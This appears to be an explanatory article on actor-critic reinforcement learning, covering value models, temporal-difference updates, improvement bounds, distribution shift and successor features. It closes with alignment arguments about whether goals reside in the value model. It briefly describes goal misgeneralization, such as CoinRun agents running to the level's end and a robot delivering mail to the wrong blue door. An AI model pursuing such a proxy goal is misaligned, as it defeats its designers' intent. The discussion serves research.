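# Agents that use a learned value model to update their policy

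## What a policy and a value model are, and how they work together

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or a robot controlled by one) learns by trial and error. When the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a reward, a number that scores how things went. Many such agents have two learned parts. The policy, or *actor*, picks the actions. The value model, or *critic*, predicts how much reward the agent will collect from then on. Actor-critic methods use the critic's predictions to train the actor, and engineers have used them on systems ranging from walking robots to chatbots.

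Two questions about pairing a policy with a value model make little sense without fairly exact definitions. The first is whether the value model helps when the agent meets conditions that were not in its training. The second is whether an agent that copes with those conditions is still pursuing the goal it was trained to pursue, or a different one that looked the same during training.

### States, returns and values

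A *state* is the information the agent has about its situation, such as a chess position or the readings from a robot's joints. An *action* is anything the agent can do in a state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing its parameters.

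The agent's objective is not the next reward but the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as the next one. An exercise in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), uses γ = 0.5 and rewards of −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, after which the episode ends. The return from the start is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. The reward of 6 contributes only 1.5 because it comes two steps after the first reward.

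Chance affects what happens next, so the useful quantities are averages over possible futures (E stands for the expected value):

- V(s) = E[G | s], the average return from state s if the agent carries on with its present policy.
- Q(s,a) = E[G | s, a], the average return if the agent first takes action a and then carries on with its present policy.
- A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the *advantage*: how much better a is than what the policy does on average in that state.

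One example, from the same textbook, is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. When its battery is low, it can search for cans, wait for people to bring them, or go and recharge. Suppose, for illustration, that it picks each of these three actions equally often, that γ = 0.9, and that its average return is 10 starting with a full battery and 8 starting with a low one.

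| Action with a low battery | What follows | Q | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Half the time, 2 cans and a battery still low; half the time, a dead battery, −3, and a rescue that ends with a full battery | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Wait | 0.2 cans on average, battery still low | 7.4 | −0.6 |
| Recharge | No cans, battery full | 9.0 | +1.0 |

Recharging earns no immediate reward, but it is still the best action because it has the highest expected return. The three Q values average to 8, which is the value of V, so the advantages average to zero. Advantages also depend on the current policy. If the robot learned to recharge every time, the advantage of recharging would fall to zero, because recharging would no longer be better than the robot's average behaviour. The value model therefore has to be updated as the policy changes.

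### One turn of the cycle

A real agent has no such table. It has rough estimates and a stream of experience, and the simplest actor-critic method in Sutton and Barto improves both parts after every single step:

1. The agent reads the state s and draws an action a from its policy.
2. It acts, receives a reward r, and lands in a new state s′.
3. It computes the *temporal-difference error*, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).
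4. It corrects the value model by moving V(s) a small fraction of δ upwards or downwards.
5. It changes the policy so that a becomes more likely in s if δ was positive, and less likely if δ was negative.

The key step is step 3, which compares V(s), the forecast from before the action, with r + γV(s′), a forecast of the same return from one step later that includes one real reward. If the later forecast is higher, things went better than expected. Step 4 uses one estimate to improve another, which is called bootstrapping. At the end of an episode, V(s′) is zero because no future rewards remain. Step 5 adds α δ ∇ln π(a|s) to the policy's parameters, where α is a step size and the gradient ∇ln π(a|s) is the direction that most raises the probability of repeating a. The textbook's version for separate episodes also multiplies this update by γ once for every step since the episode began.

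Now the robot goes searching with a low battery, and the battery dies. The error is δ = −3 + 0.9 × 10 − 8 = −2. With a step size of 0.1, the value model's estimate for a low battery drops from 8 to 7.8. Say the policy stores one preference number per action, all zero at first, and converts them to probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. With a step size of 0.3, the preference for searching falls by 0.4 and the other two rise by 0.2. The probability of searching falls from 33.3% to 21.5%, and the probabilities of waiting and recharging rise to 39.2% each.

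Had the search succeeded, the error would have been 2 + 0.9 × 8 − 8 = +1.2, and the probability of searching would have risen to 41.7%. So half of the time the update encourages a below-average action. Over many repetitions, though, +1.2 and −2 average to −0.4, which is exactly the advantage of searching in the table. The average error always equals the advantage if V is accurate. When V is wrong, its errors carry over into the policy's updates. If the value model put a full battery at 14 instead of 10, a breakdown would produce an error of −3 + 12.6 − 8 = +1.6, and the update would make the robot more likely to run its battery flat.

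Over many episodes, the same error passes information about a reward back to earlier states. Sutton and Barto give an example in which a fixed sequence of states leads to a single reward of size R and all the estimates start at zero. On the first run, the error is zero until the reward arrives, and then it is R. On later runs, the estimate rises for the state just before the reward, then for the one before that, until the estimate for every state leading up to the reward is R and the errors along the way disappear. If the reward then does not arrive, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − R = −R. (They use the example to explain recordings from monkeys, whose dopamine neurons fire below their normal rate when expected juice does not come.) This is useful for an agent in a changing world because it gets a learning signal as soon as an expected reward fails to arrive.

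### What each part lacks alone

A policy can learn without a value model. The classic method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent finishes an episode, adds up its rewards, and adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed. But a return of 50 might be good from one state and bad from another, and the policy π(a|s) does not indicate which. The updates are therefore very noisy, and learning is slow. Subtracting the value model's estimate V(s) from the return removes much of the noise without changing the average update, and it made learning much faster on a small corridor task in Sutton and Barto. Sutton and Barto do not count this method as actor-critic, because it uses the value model only as a baseline and not for bootstrapping. Many later writers use the term more loosely, for any method in which a value model's estimates change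 the policy.

Bootstrapping lets the agent learn after every step instead of waiting for the end of the episode, and it makes the updates less noisy, but errors in V bias them. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, describes the benefit in terms of tactics and strategy. An actor that learns from immediate reward alone is a tactical learner, and it does poorly when the reward comes much later. The critic includes its forecast of long-term reward in the immediate signal, so the actor can pursue a strategic objective while still learning only tactically.

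Without a policy, an agent whose value model estimates Q can still choose among a few actions by comparing them all and taking the one with the highest value. If the model estimates only V, the agent must also predict where each action leads, which is easy in tic-tac-toe but hard in most other settings. Continuous actions are harder still, because the agent can't compare them all. For a motor that accepts any voltage, Q can score a given voltage, but finding the best one is an optimisation problem that the agent would have to solve at every time step. A policy network gives an answer directly, for example by outputting the mean and spread of a bell curve from which the agent draws its voltage. Researchers call the step from a learned value model to a policy that acts on it *policy extraction*.

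### Value is not reward

The value model is different from the reward, and later arguments about goals depend on this distinction. The reward comes from the environment or the designers and defines the task, while the value model is a learned forecast of future reward. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win and 0 for every move before that, while the value of a mid-game position could be 0.6. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, since without rewards there would be nothing to predict, but they add that decisions are based on values. Barto made the same distinction within the critic, between a fixed part that assigns the reward (in an animal, evolution wired it in) and an adaptive part that learns to predict it.

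A *reward model*, unlike a value model, stands in for the reward itself. Designers use one when they cannot write the reward down as a rule, and typically train it on human judgements of which outputs are better. For a system that writes answers, a reward model might score the finished answer, and a value model would predict that score from the half-written one. A faulty reward model gives the agent the wrong goal, while a faulty value model gives wrong estimates of progress towards a goal that may be fine. Neither should be used in place of the other. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it might then find ways to take pieces and lose the game.

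### Origins

Learning from the difference between successive forecasts goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. The two-part agent took its familiar form in Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, where one element learned to push a cart left or right so that a pole hinged to it stayed upright. The only outside feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track, often long after the mistake, and a second element learned to turn that signal into a moment-to-moment evaluation. Later theorists studied how to run the two learning processes together, among them Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, who had the actor and the critic learn on two different time scales. Three descendants turn up constantly in current work:

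- PPO (proximal policy optimization, 2017) limits how far each update can move the policy.
- SAC (soft actor-critic, 2018) adds a bonus for keeping actions varied, which encourages exploration.
- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient, 2018) trains two value models and uses the lower of their estimates, to counter overestimation.

### When conditions change

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Fog causes a shift in observations, because it changes what a driver sees but not how the car or the road behaves. Ice causes a shift in dynamics, because it changes how the car responds to the same turn of the wheel. If a taxi firm stops paying its drivers for speed and starts paying them for a smooth ride, the reward shifts, even though the car and the road stay the same.

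These changes affect a value model differently. In fog, the policy and the value model receive the same unfamiliar input, so the value model's forecast may be wrong just when the policy's action is. A change in dynamics or reward can show up in the temporal-difference error, but only if the agent still receives rewards, and a robot in somebody's kitchen may receive none.

When rewards do arrive and both parts keep learning, adaptation can be quick. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto tested this on a simulated cart and pole in *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), using the 1983 learning system. The system failed an average of 68 times before it learned to balance the standard pole. When they made the pole ten times heavier, performance dropped, but the system recovered after 20 more failures, compared with 86 for a system that learned on the heavy pole from scratch. They also added a small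 penalty whenever the pole stood within one degree of vertical, and the share of time it spent there fell from 22% to 8%. A larger penalty reduced that share further, but the system then failed more often, because the penalty for failure was now relatively smaller. They did not compare the system with a policy that learned without a value model, so the results do not isolate the value model's contribution.

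Most agents today do not keep learning like this. Designers usually deploy only the policy, because it is enough to determine behaviour. A deployed agent that changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters is doing *test-time adaptation*. In one version, called *steering*, the parameters of both the policy and the value model stay fixed, and the agent uses this *frozen value model* to choose or adjust individual actions. A frozen value model does not update when the world changes, so steering depends on its old forecasts still being roughly right.

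An agent can fail in two ways when conditions change after training. Suppose a delivery robot learned its job in a building where the mail room had the only blue door. In a new building, it may bump into walls and get stuck on the stairs, which is a *capability failure*. Or it may navigate well but deliver the mail to a closet with a blue door. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent stays competent but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. Agents in the video game CoinRun did this when they ran to the end of the level after researchers had moved the coin elsewhere. Both failures produce low reward, so telling them apart requires looking at what the agent is competently doing. A value model from the same training won't necessarily prevent goal misgeneralization, because "blue door" and "mail room" predicted reward equally well in that training. The taxi driver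 who still hurries after the pay rules change also acts against the designers' wishes, but this isn't goal misgeneralization, because the driver is pursuing the goal that the old rules taught.

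## When a value model improves a policy: the mathematics

A value model can serve as a baseline in a policy's training, as part of a learning target, or as the quantity the policy maximises. This choice determines how much the policy learns about the agent's goal from the value model and how much it learns directly from the rewards. A value model used only as a baseline doesn't define any of the goal, so its mistakes can slow learning but can't redirect it. When the policy maximises the value model's output, it also learns the value model's mistakes.

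### Baseline, target or objective

REINFORCE changes the policy's parameters by G ∇ln π(a|s), where G is the return. Subtracting a baseline b(s) from G changes the average update by b(s) times the average of ∇ln π(a|s) over the policy's actions. That average is always zero:

Σ π(a|s) ∇ln π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all the actions in the state. The first step holds because ∇ln π = ∇π/π, and the rest follows because the probabilities add up to 1 for any parameters.

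Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability, and left returns 10 while right returns 12. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, its preference for going right changes by 0.5 × 12 = +6 whenever it goes right and by −0.5 × 10 = −5 whenever it goes left, an average of +0.5. With a baseline of 11, the true average return, the change is +0.5 for both actions. With a baseline of 100, which is far too high, the changes are −44 for right and +45 for left. The average is still +0.5, but the agent would need thousands of tries for such a small average to show through such large swings. The average is guaranteed to stay the same only if the baseline does not depend on which action the agent chose.

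Bootstrapping is different. Say the value model's estimate is off by e(s) in each state s. The average temporal-difference error for action a is then

A(s,a) + γE[e(s′)] − e(s)

The last term is the same for every action, so it behaves like a baseline and drops out. The middle term does not, because different actions lead to different next states. A value model that overestimates every state by the same amount does no harm, whereas one that overestimates only the states behind one door pushes the policy through that door. (An overrated full battery misled the can-collecting robot in the same way.)

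The agent can reduce the bias by collecting n real rewards before using the value model's forecast, which multiplies the forecast's error by γⁿ instead of γ. At γ = 0.9, about 35% of the error remains after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. At γ = 0.99, about 60% remains even after fifty. Each extra reward also adds noise to the estimate. The widely used generalized advantage estimation formula averages the estimates for all values of n, with weights set by λ. At λ = 0 the agent uses the one-step error, and at λ = 1 the value model is only a baseline. Engineers who train with PPO often set λ to about 0.95, so most of the training target still comes from real rewards.

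In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient, the forerunner of TD3), TD3 and SAC, the value model supplies the objective itself. The DDPG policy outputs a single action a = μ(s), and the update is

∇ₐQ(s,a) · ∇μ(s)

The first factor is the direction in which to change the action to raise the value model's score, Q, and the second converts that direction into a change in the policy's parameters. The formula contains no reward term, so rewards affect the policy only through the training of Q. If a motor works best at 3 volts but the learned Q keeps rising towards 9 because the training data stopped at 5, the policy moves towards 9. The update depends on the slope of Q, so adding 100 to every Q value would change nothing, but a small local error that changes the slope can reverse the update. SAC adds its bonus for variety but otherwise follows the slope of Q in the same way.

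Given a fixed Q, engineers could train such a policy without any rewards. A robot with a frozen value model can therefore adapt where no rewards are available. However, the policy can't reflect the designers' reward more accurately than Q does.

### Why acting on values improves a policy

For example, an agent might have to deliver a parcel across a river for a reward of 10 on arrival. The route over the bridge takes two steps, and a detour takes four. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the bridge route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the detour is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

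The basic result about acting on values is Richard Bellman's *policy improvement theorem*. Given the exact value model of a policy π, a new policy is at least as good as π from every state if, in every state, it chooses an action whose Q value is at least V(s). By assumption, an agent that makes the new choice once and then returns to π does no worse than if it had followed π throughout. If it makes the new choice twice, the second choice is also no worse than following π from the state the first one led to. The same argument extends to any number of steps.

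Suppose the agent's old policy always sets out over the bridge but turns back from the middle 60% of the time. Under this policy, being in the middle of the bridge is worth 7.78 and setting out over it is worth 7.00. A greedy policy, which takes the highest-valued action everywhere, switches to the detour because the detour is worth 7.29. It would also continue from the middle of the bridge, where going on is worth 10 and turning back is worth 6.30. The new policy earns 7.29, which is an improvement, though it takes the wrong route. The bridge had a low value only because the old policy often turned back. When the value model evaluates the new policy, which would no longer turn back, setting out over the bridge is worth 9, so the next greedy update returns to it.

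### The states that the new policy visits

The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gave an exact formula, now called the *performance difference lemma*. For any old policy π and new policy π′,

V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[A^π(s,a)] / (1 − γ)

where the average is over the states and actions of the *new* policy, with later visits counting for less. The proof adds up the old value model's temporal-difference errors along a path that the new policy takes:

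δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … − V^π(s₀)

The forecasts in successive terms cancel, leaving only the real rewards and the first forecast. On average, the left side is the sum of discounted advantages, and the right side is the new policy's return minus the old policy's. On the bridge, switching from the policy that turns back to one that always crosses gives an advantage of zero at the start and 10 − 7.78 = 2.22 in the middle. Discounted by one step, the 2.22 becomes 2.00, and adding this to the old policy's return of 7.00 gives the new policy's return of 9.

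The agent collected its data with the old policy, which causes a problem that Kakade and Langford called "measure mismatch". Suppose the agent has only taken the detour, and the value model estimates that the middle of the bridge is worth 10. If the bridge has a hole where the agent gets stuck, the greedy update cuts the return from 7.29 to zero, even though the value model was perfectly accurate in every state the agent had visited.

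Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, used the lemma to show that the true improvement lies within E/(1 − γ) of the improvement that the value model predicts, where E is the model's average error over the states and actions of the new policy. Errors on other states and actions don't affect this bound.

Learning can also cut off the data it needs. In a two-state example from Kakade and Langford, the agent at first spent 80% of its time in the first state and 20% in the second. As it followed the policy gradient, its share of time in the second state fell to about one in ten million. It then had almost no data from the state where it still needed to improve, so its reward stayed flat for a very long time.

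### How much a wrong estimate can cost

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, worked out the worst case for a greedy policy. If every Q estimate is within ε of the value under the best possible policy, then

loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

The greedy policy picks a worse action only if that action's estimated value is at least as high as the better action's. Each estimate is off by at most ε, so the true gap between the two actions is at most 2ε. In the worst case, the agent loses 2ε at every step, for a total discounted loss of 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1 − γ). An error of 0.1 can therefore reduce the discounted return by up to 2 at γ = 0.9, 20 at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.999.

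Actual losses are often far smaller than the bound, because errors affect the agent's choice only if they change the order of the actions. The two routes across the river differ in value by 1.71, so no error below about 0.85 can reverse the choice between them. With ε = 0.5, the agent still takes the bridge and loses nothing, although the bound allows a loss of 10, which is more than the bridge is worth.

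The bound has other limits, and Singh and Yee pointed out several of them:

- Nobody can measure ε directly, because that would require knowing the best policy's values. It can be bounded by the largest inconsistency between successive forecasts, but this costs another factor of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an inconsistency of 0.01 in a model of V allows a loss of up to 198.
- A small loss in return is not always close to success. If γ = 0.5 and the agent could reach a reward of 10 on its tenth step, never getting there costs less than 0.02.
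- The result guarantees good behaviour from good estimates, but not that learning will produce good estimates.

The bound also depends on the largest error in any state, and nobody can rule out a large error somewhere in a neural network's output. For a greedy policy built on estimates of the *current* policy's V, Kakade and Langford cite a similar limit: the new policy can be worse than the old one by up to 2γε/(1 − γ). So when the estimates are approximate, the improvement theorem's guarantee of no loss weakens to a limit on the loss. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that the guarantees cover tables or something close to them, while practitioners use large networks, which can oscillate or even settle on the worst policy. It proposes algorithms meant to restore the guarantees for any kind of approximator.

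### Small steps and pessimism

One remedy is to keep the new policy close to the old one, so that it visits much the same states. As *Safe Policy Iteration* puts the idea, one policy's Q function can predict another's performance well when the two lead to similar states. Kakade and Langford did this by mixing the policies:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′

Here π′ is the greedy policy, and α is the probability of following it at any step. The guaranteed gain grows in proportion to α, while the penalty for visiting unfamiliar states grows roughly as α². A small enough α therefore improves the policy if the greedy policy's actions have a positive advantage on average across the states that the old policy visits. If that average is 𝔸 and the largest possible reward is R, with values scaled to run from 0 to R, then α = (1 − γ)𝔸/4R guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/8R.

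These steps are tiny. At γ = 0.99, the formula keeps α at or below 0.0025, a limit Sandhu and Parr also give, so the agent follows the new policy on at most one decision in 400. In practice, researchers use looser limits. TRPO (trust region policy optimization, 2015) caps the average distance between the old and new policies' probabilities, and this cap defines the *trust region*. PPO removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%. If an action had a probability of 0.30 and turned out well, there is no gain from raising that probability above 0.36. Sandhu and Parr report that typical updates in TRPO and PPO are at least 20 times too large for the theory to guarantee improvement. Muesli, a later actor-critic method, allows changes so large that the theorem guarantees nothing about the result. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why these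 methods often work well.

A trust region limits the damage from a single update, but damage can still build up over many updates. To prevent this, the agent has to collect new data after each small update and use it to correct the value model before the next one. An agent that learns from a fixed set of records can't do this, so if its value model overrates an action that never appears in the records, it has no data to correct the error. Researchers handle this case by making the value model pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), for example, adds a term to the value model's training that lowers Q for the actions the current policy would take and raises it for the actions in the records.

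Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a close relative of CQL and found out what this does to the values. They assumed a finite table of states and actions, positive rewards and a particular training loss, and set the strength of the pessimism to 1. The learned value of an action then converges to

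Q^β(s,a) × β(a|s) / π(a|s)

where β is the policy that produced the records. The values are those of the old policy, scaled up for actions it took more often than the new policy does and scaled down for the rest. The resulting policy is the same as one from a much simpler method, which evaluates the old policy, improves on it once and penalises any departure from it. The researchers note that practical versions of the two methods don't always behave alike, though their experiments bore out several predictions of the theory.

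Applying the formula to the river example shows how strong this pessimism is. Suppose the records come from an agent that took the detour on nine trips out of ten and never turned back on the bridge. The new policy's probabilities are proportional to Q^β times β, which is 0.9 for the bridge and 6.56 for the detour. It takes the bridge on 12% of trips, up from 10%, even though the value model's estimates are exact and the bridge is better. A less pessimistic setting would shift the policy further toward the bridge. Pessimism protects the agent from overrated actions but also makes it pass up some good ones. It does not protect the agent from a familiar action whose results have changed since the records were made.

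### Sampling the next policy's states

Sandhu and Parr proposed a different answer to the mismatch. Instead of keeping the new policy near the old data, the agent collects data where the new policy is going to go. They call this *approximate next policy sampling*. It separates the policy under evaluation, the target policy, from the one that collects the data:

1. The agent gathers experience with the data-collecting policy.
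2. The value model learns the values of the target policy from that experience, with a correction for the fact that a different policy chose the actions.
3. The data-collecting policy takes a small step towards what the value model recommends.
4. When the value estimates have stopped changing much, or after a set number of rounds, the data-collecting policy becomes the new target policy. Otherwise the target stays as it is, and the cycle repeats.

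By the time of the switch, the value model has already learned from the states the new policy visits. The target policy can therefore change a lot at once, as long as the data-collecting policy changes little between rounds.

Sandhu and Parr compared an ordinary PPO agent with one modified in this way on a small four-room map, where the agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the bottom right. The PPO agent's performance collapsed around round 80. Its value model had overestimated some rarely visited areas, and the policy got worse there. The policy then learned to avoid those areas, so the value model lacked the data needed to correct its estimates. The modified agent kept its first target policy until round 30 and later found the best policy.

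The results on larger tasks were more mixed. On 16 Atari games, with five training runs each, the version that waited for stable estimates scored higher than PPO on 11. The improvement was statistically significant on six games, at the lenient threshold of p = 0.1, and no game showed a significantly worse score. The method's target policy changed nearly twice as much per update as PPO's. On simulated robots, its median score was 100.2% of PPO's, and a simpler version that switched at fixed intervals reached 97.4%. Sandhu and Parr suspect that the correction in step 2 is too noisy there, because a policy for continuous actions can put nearly all its probability on a narrow range of actions. Step 4 also has a weakness, which is that the estimates can stop changing while they are still wrong.

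All of this assumes a fixed environment, where states are new only because the policy has changed. When the environment changes, the lemma still applies, but the old advantages may be wrong even in familiar states.

### When the bridge changes

The bridge's value of 9 depends on a reward of 10, a two-step journey and a policy that doesn't turn back halfway. The value alone doesn't show how much each contributed, and it can become wrong if any of them changes.

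Suppose the ground becomes slippery and each step fails with probability 0.2, leaving the agent where it was. One step from arrival, the value x satisfies x = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9x, so x = 9.76. Each additional step away multiplies the value by 0.72/0.82, so the bridge is worth about 8.57 and the detour about 6.60. The values in the frozen value model are now all too high, but they are still in the right order, so the agent still takes the better route. If only the bridge were slippery, its steps would have to fail about 53% of the time before the detour became better.

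Now suppose the bridge closes, and an agent that tries it ends up back at the start after two steps. The true value of trying the bridge once and then taking the detour is 0.9² × 7.29, or about 5.90. A frozen value model still assigns trying the bridge a value of 9. An agent that acts greedily on that model will keep trying the bridge forever and earn a return of zero.

| Change | Bridge, true value | Detour, true value | Route with a frozen value model | Route after relearning |
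|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.00 | 7.29 | Bridge | Bridge |
| Each step fails with probability 0.2 | 8.57 | 6.60 | Bridge | Bridge |
| Bridge closes | 5.90 | 7.29 | Bridge, repeatedly | Detour |
| Recipient moves to the near bank | 0 | 0 | Bridge, to the old address | New address, once the agent has found the reward |

A value model that keeps learning will correct itself, though not immediately. Suppose the agent moves each estimate halfway to its target after every step and always takes the route with the higher estimate. On the first trip after the closure, it reaches the middle of the bridge without any error. The next step puts it back at the start, with an error of 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. This lowers the estimate for the middle of the bridge, but the estimate for setting out over it is still 9. That estimate falls to 8.57 on the second trip, then to 8.06, 7.55 and 7.06 on the next three.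 Since 7.06 is below the detour's 7.29, the agent switches to the detour. The estimate then stays at 7.06 because the agent no longer tries the bridge, so it won't find out if the bridge is repaired unless it sometimes explores.

If the value model is frozen while the policy keeps learning from real rewards, those rewards can correct the policy less the more its objective depends on the value model. If the value model is only a baseline, the agent compares whole returns. A trip that keeps going back to the bridge earns 0 and one that takes the detour earns 7.29, so on average the policy shifts to the detour. With one-step bootstrapping, setting out over the bridge produces an error of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 every time, so the policy gets no signal to avoid it. Setting out on the detour produces 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71, so the policy learns to avoid the only route that works. A policy updated to maximize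 a frozen Q also keeps choosing the bridge.

Old data can mislead even an agent that keeps learning. In *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that combine new experience with data from before a change in dynamics. They argue, from an earlier result about one-step problems, that no such method can be guaranteed to beat learning from new experience alone without some prior knowledge of how much the dynamics have changed. Given a limit on the change, their algorithm makes two optimistic estimates of each action's value, one from new data and one from all the data with an allowance for the change, and uses the lower. The old data then reduce the exploration needed only where the possible change is small compared with the gap in value between an action and the best one. In the river example, old records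 of the detour would still be useful, but not those of the bridge.

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, also found that agents can misjudge the size of values and still rank actions correctly. Their agents moved around a three-by-four grid, with a reward of +1 on one square and −1 on another, and sometimes slipped sideways. The researchers varied the chance of slipping and the penalty for each step. Agents trained with different chances of slipping but only one step penalty had the worst value estimates of the four groups, with an average error of 0.263, yet they chose the best action in 91.3% of states. Agents trained with a single chance of slipping had a smaller average error, 0.186, but chose the best action in only 86.8% of states. The ranking of actions can still change with the chance of slipping, because a longer route that stays clear of the −1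 square becomes better when slipping is common enough in this grid.

The last row of the table covers a change in reward. The recipient has moved to a house on the agent's own bank, three steps from the start. The agent's forecasts of where each step leads are still correct, so relearning them would not help. If the value model is frozen, the agent will keep taking the efficient route across the bridge to the old house, which is now empty. If the value model is learning, the first visit produces an error of 0 − 10 = −10, which shows that the reward has gone but not where it went. The agent has to come across the reward at the new house, or somebody has to tell it where the reward is.

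### Separating the reward from the dynamics

A value model would be easier to update if it stored the reward and the dynamics separately. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to do this, building on an idea that Peter Dayan published in 1993. They describe each step by a list of features φ, such as "arrived at the old address" and "arrived at the new address", and write the reward as a weighted sum of them, φ·w. The *successor features* ψ(s,a) are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows its policy. The value is then

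Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a) · w

The weights w encode the reward, and ψ encodes the dynamics and the policy. An agent learns ψ as it learns ordinary values, with each feature in place of the reward. It can estimate w separately by regressing the rewards it has seen on the features.

Suppose the agent has learned a policy for each address. Crossing the bridge to the old address has ψ = (0.9, 0), and walking to the new address has ψ = (0, 0.81). While the recipient lives at the old address, w = (10, 0), and the two policies score 9 and 0. After the move, w = (0, 10), and they score 0 and 8.1. The agent changes its destination as soon as it knows the new w, without relearning any values.

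To choose among stored policies, Barreto and colleagues extended the policy improvement theorem. In each state, the agent works out every stored policy's Q values for the new reward and takes the action with the highest value in any of them. If the values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy, and it can be better than all of them when different policies are best in different states. If the values are off by up to ε, it can fall short of the best stored policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), the same penalty as for a single policy. A second theorem limits the loss compared with the best possible policy for the new task:

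loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance to the nearest known task + ε)

The distance is between the tasks' weights w, and φ_max is the largest size of the features. The bound is loose. If the reward at the old address dropped from 10 to 9, the bound would allow a loss of 20, though the agent would lose nothing. But it expresses the sensible idea that an agent should do well on a task if it has already solved a similar one.

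In one test by Barreto and colleagues, an agent moved through four rooms picking up objects. The rewards for three types of object changed every 20,000 steps, across 250 tasks. Agents with successor features collected more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies in a simpler way, and that method collected about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In another test, a simulated robot arm trained to reach four targets also got better at reaching eight others it had never practised. The arm's agent received a description of each task, so it didn't have to discover that the reward had changed.

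The method has limits. If the agent has never learned a route to the new address, it has no such route to select, because every stored ψ has a zero in the component for that address. If no feature describes the new address, no choice of w can represent the reward there. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that the features don't capture exactly. ψ also still depends on the policy as well as the dynamics. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that ψ reflects the sequences of states that one particular policy produces, so the ψ of a policy that used to turn back on the bridge includes turning back.

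Changed dynamics are the most serious problem. Barreto and colleagues assumed that only the reward changes. If the bridge closes, ψ for crossing it is still 0.9, so the agent calculates 0.9 × 10 = 9 and walks onto it. It has to relearn ψ from experience, much as it would relearn ordinary values. Even a slight change in the environment can make transfer worse, according to *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021). When the dynamics keep changing, the features and ψ have to adapt at the same time, which can make learning unstable, according to *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026).

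Nikulski and colleagues tried to separate the dynamics as well by adding a second set of weights that describes how the environment responds to actions. On their grid, they tested combinations of slipping and step cost, most of which were absent from training. The full method chose the best action in 93.6% of states, compared with 86.7% for an existing method that adjusts only to the reward. But the researchers gave the agent the features and the correct weights for each test. The formula is also exact for only one step into the new dynamics. Beyond that, it uses what the agent learned under the old dynamics, and the error bound grows quickly. At γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies a mismatch in reward by 20, while its largest term for a mismatch in dynamics has a factor of 1,800.

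## Does the value model hold the agent's goals? The arguments

The courier with a frozen value model keeps walking to the old house after the recipient has moved. Reaching the old house still seems to be its goal, and this goal seems to be in the value model, because the model's outputs lead the courier there. If that is true of agents in general, designers could inspect and correct the value model and leave the rest of the agent alone. But an agent with a corrected value model might behave as before if the policy holds goals of its own.

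Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have argued about this mainly in essays and online discussions. They usually have in mind a future agent with a third learned part, a *world model*, which predicts the results of actions. The agent generates several plans, the world model predicts the result of each, and the value model scores those results. An agent that plans this way is *model-based*, and one that acts without a world model is *model-free*.

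### The case for the value model

Seth Herd's *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023) extrapolates from the dopamine system to human preferences in general. If a red light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a food pellet, the mouse's dopamine system comes to respond to the light and stops responding to the pellet. If the pellet follows only half the time, the light triggers about half as much dopamine. A critic behaves in roughly the same way. Herd suggests that when somebody values freedom, the idea of freedom triggers a forecast of reward, as the light does in the mouse. He acknowledges that there is no direct evidence for such abstract cases.

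On this view, the value model controls behaviour in two ways. When an agent deliberates, it picks the plan whose imagined outcomes the value model scores highest. When it acts out of habit, it doesn't consult the value model, but the value model trained the habit. Aligning the value model would therefore change deliberate choices immediately and habits gradually.

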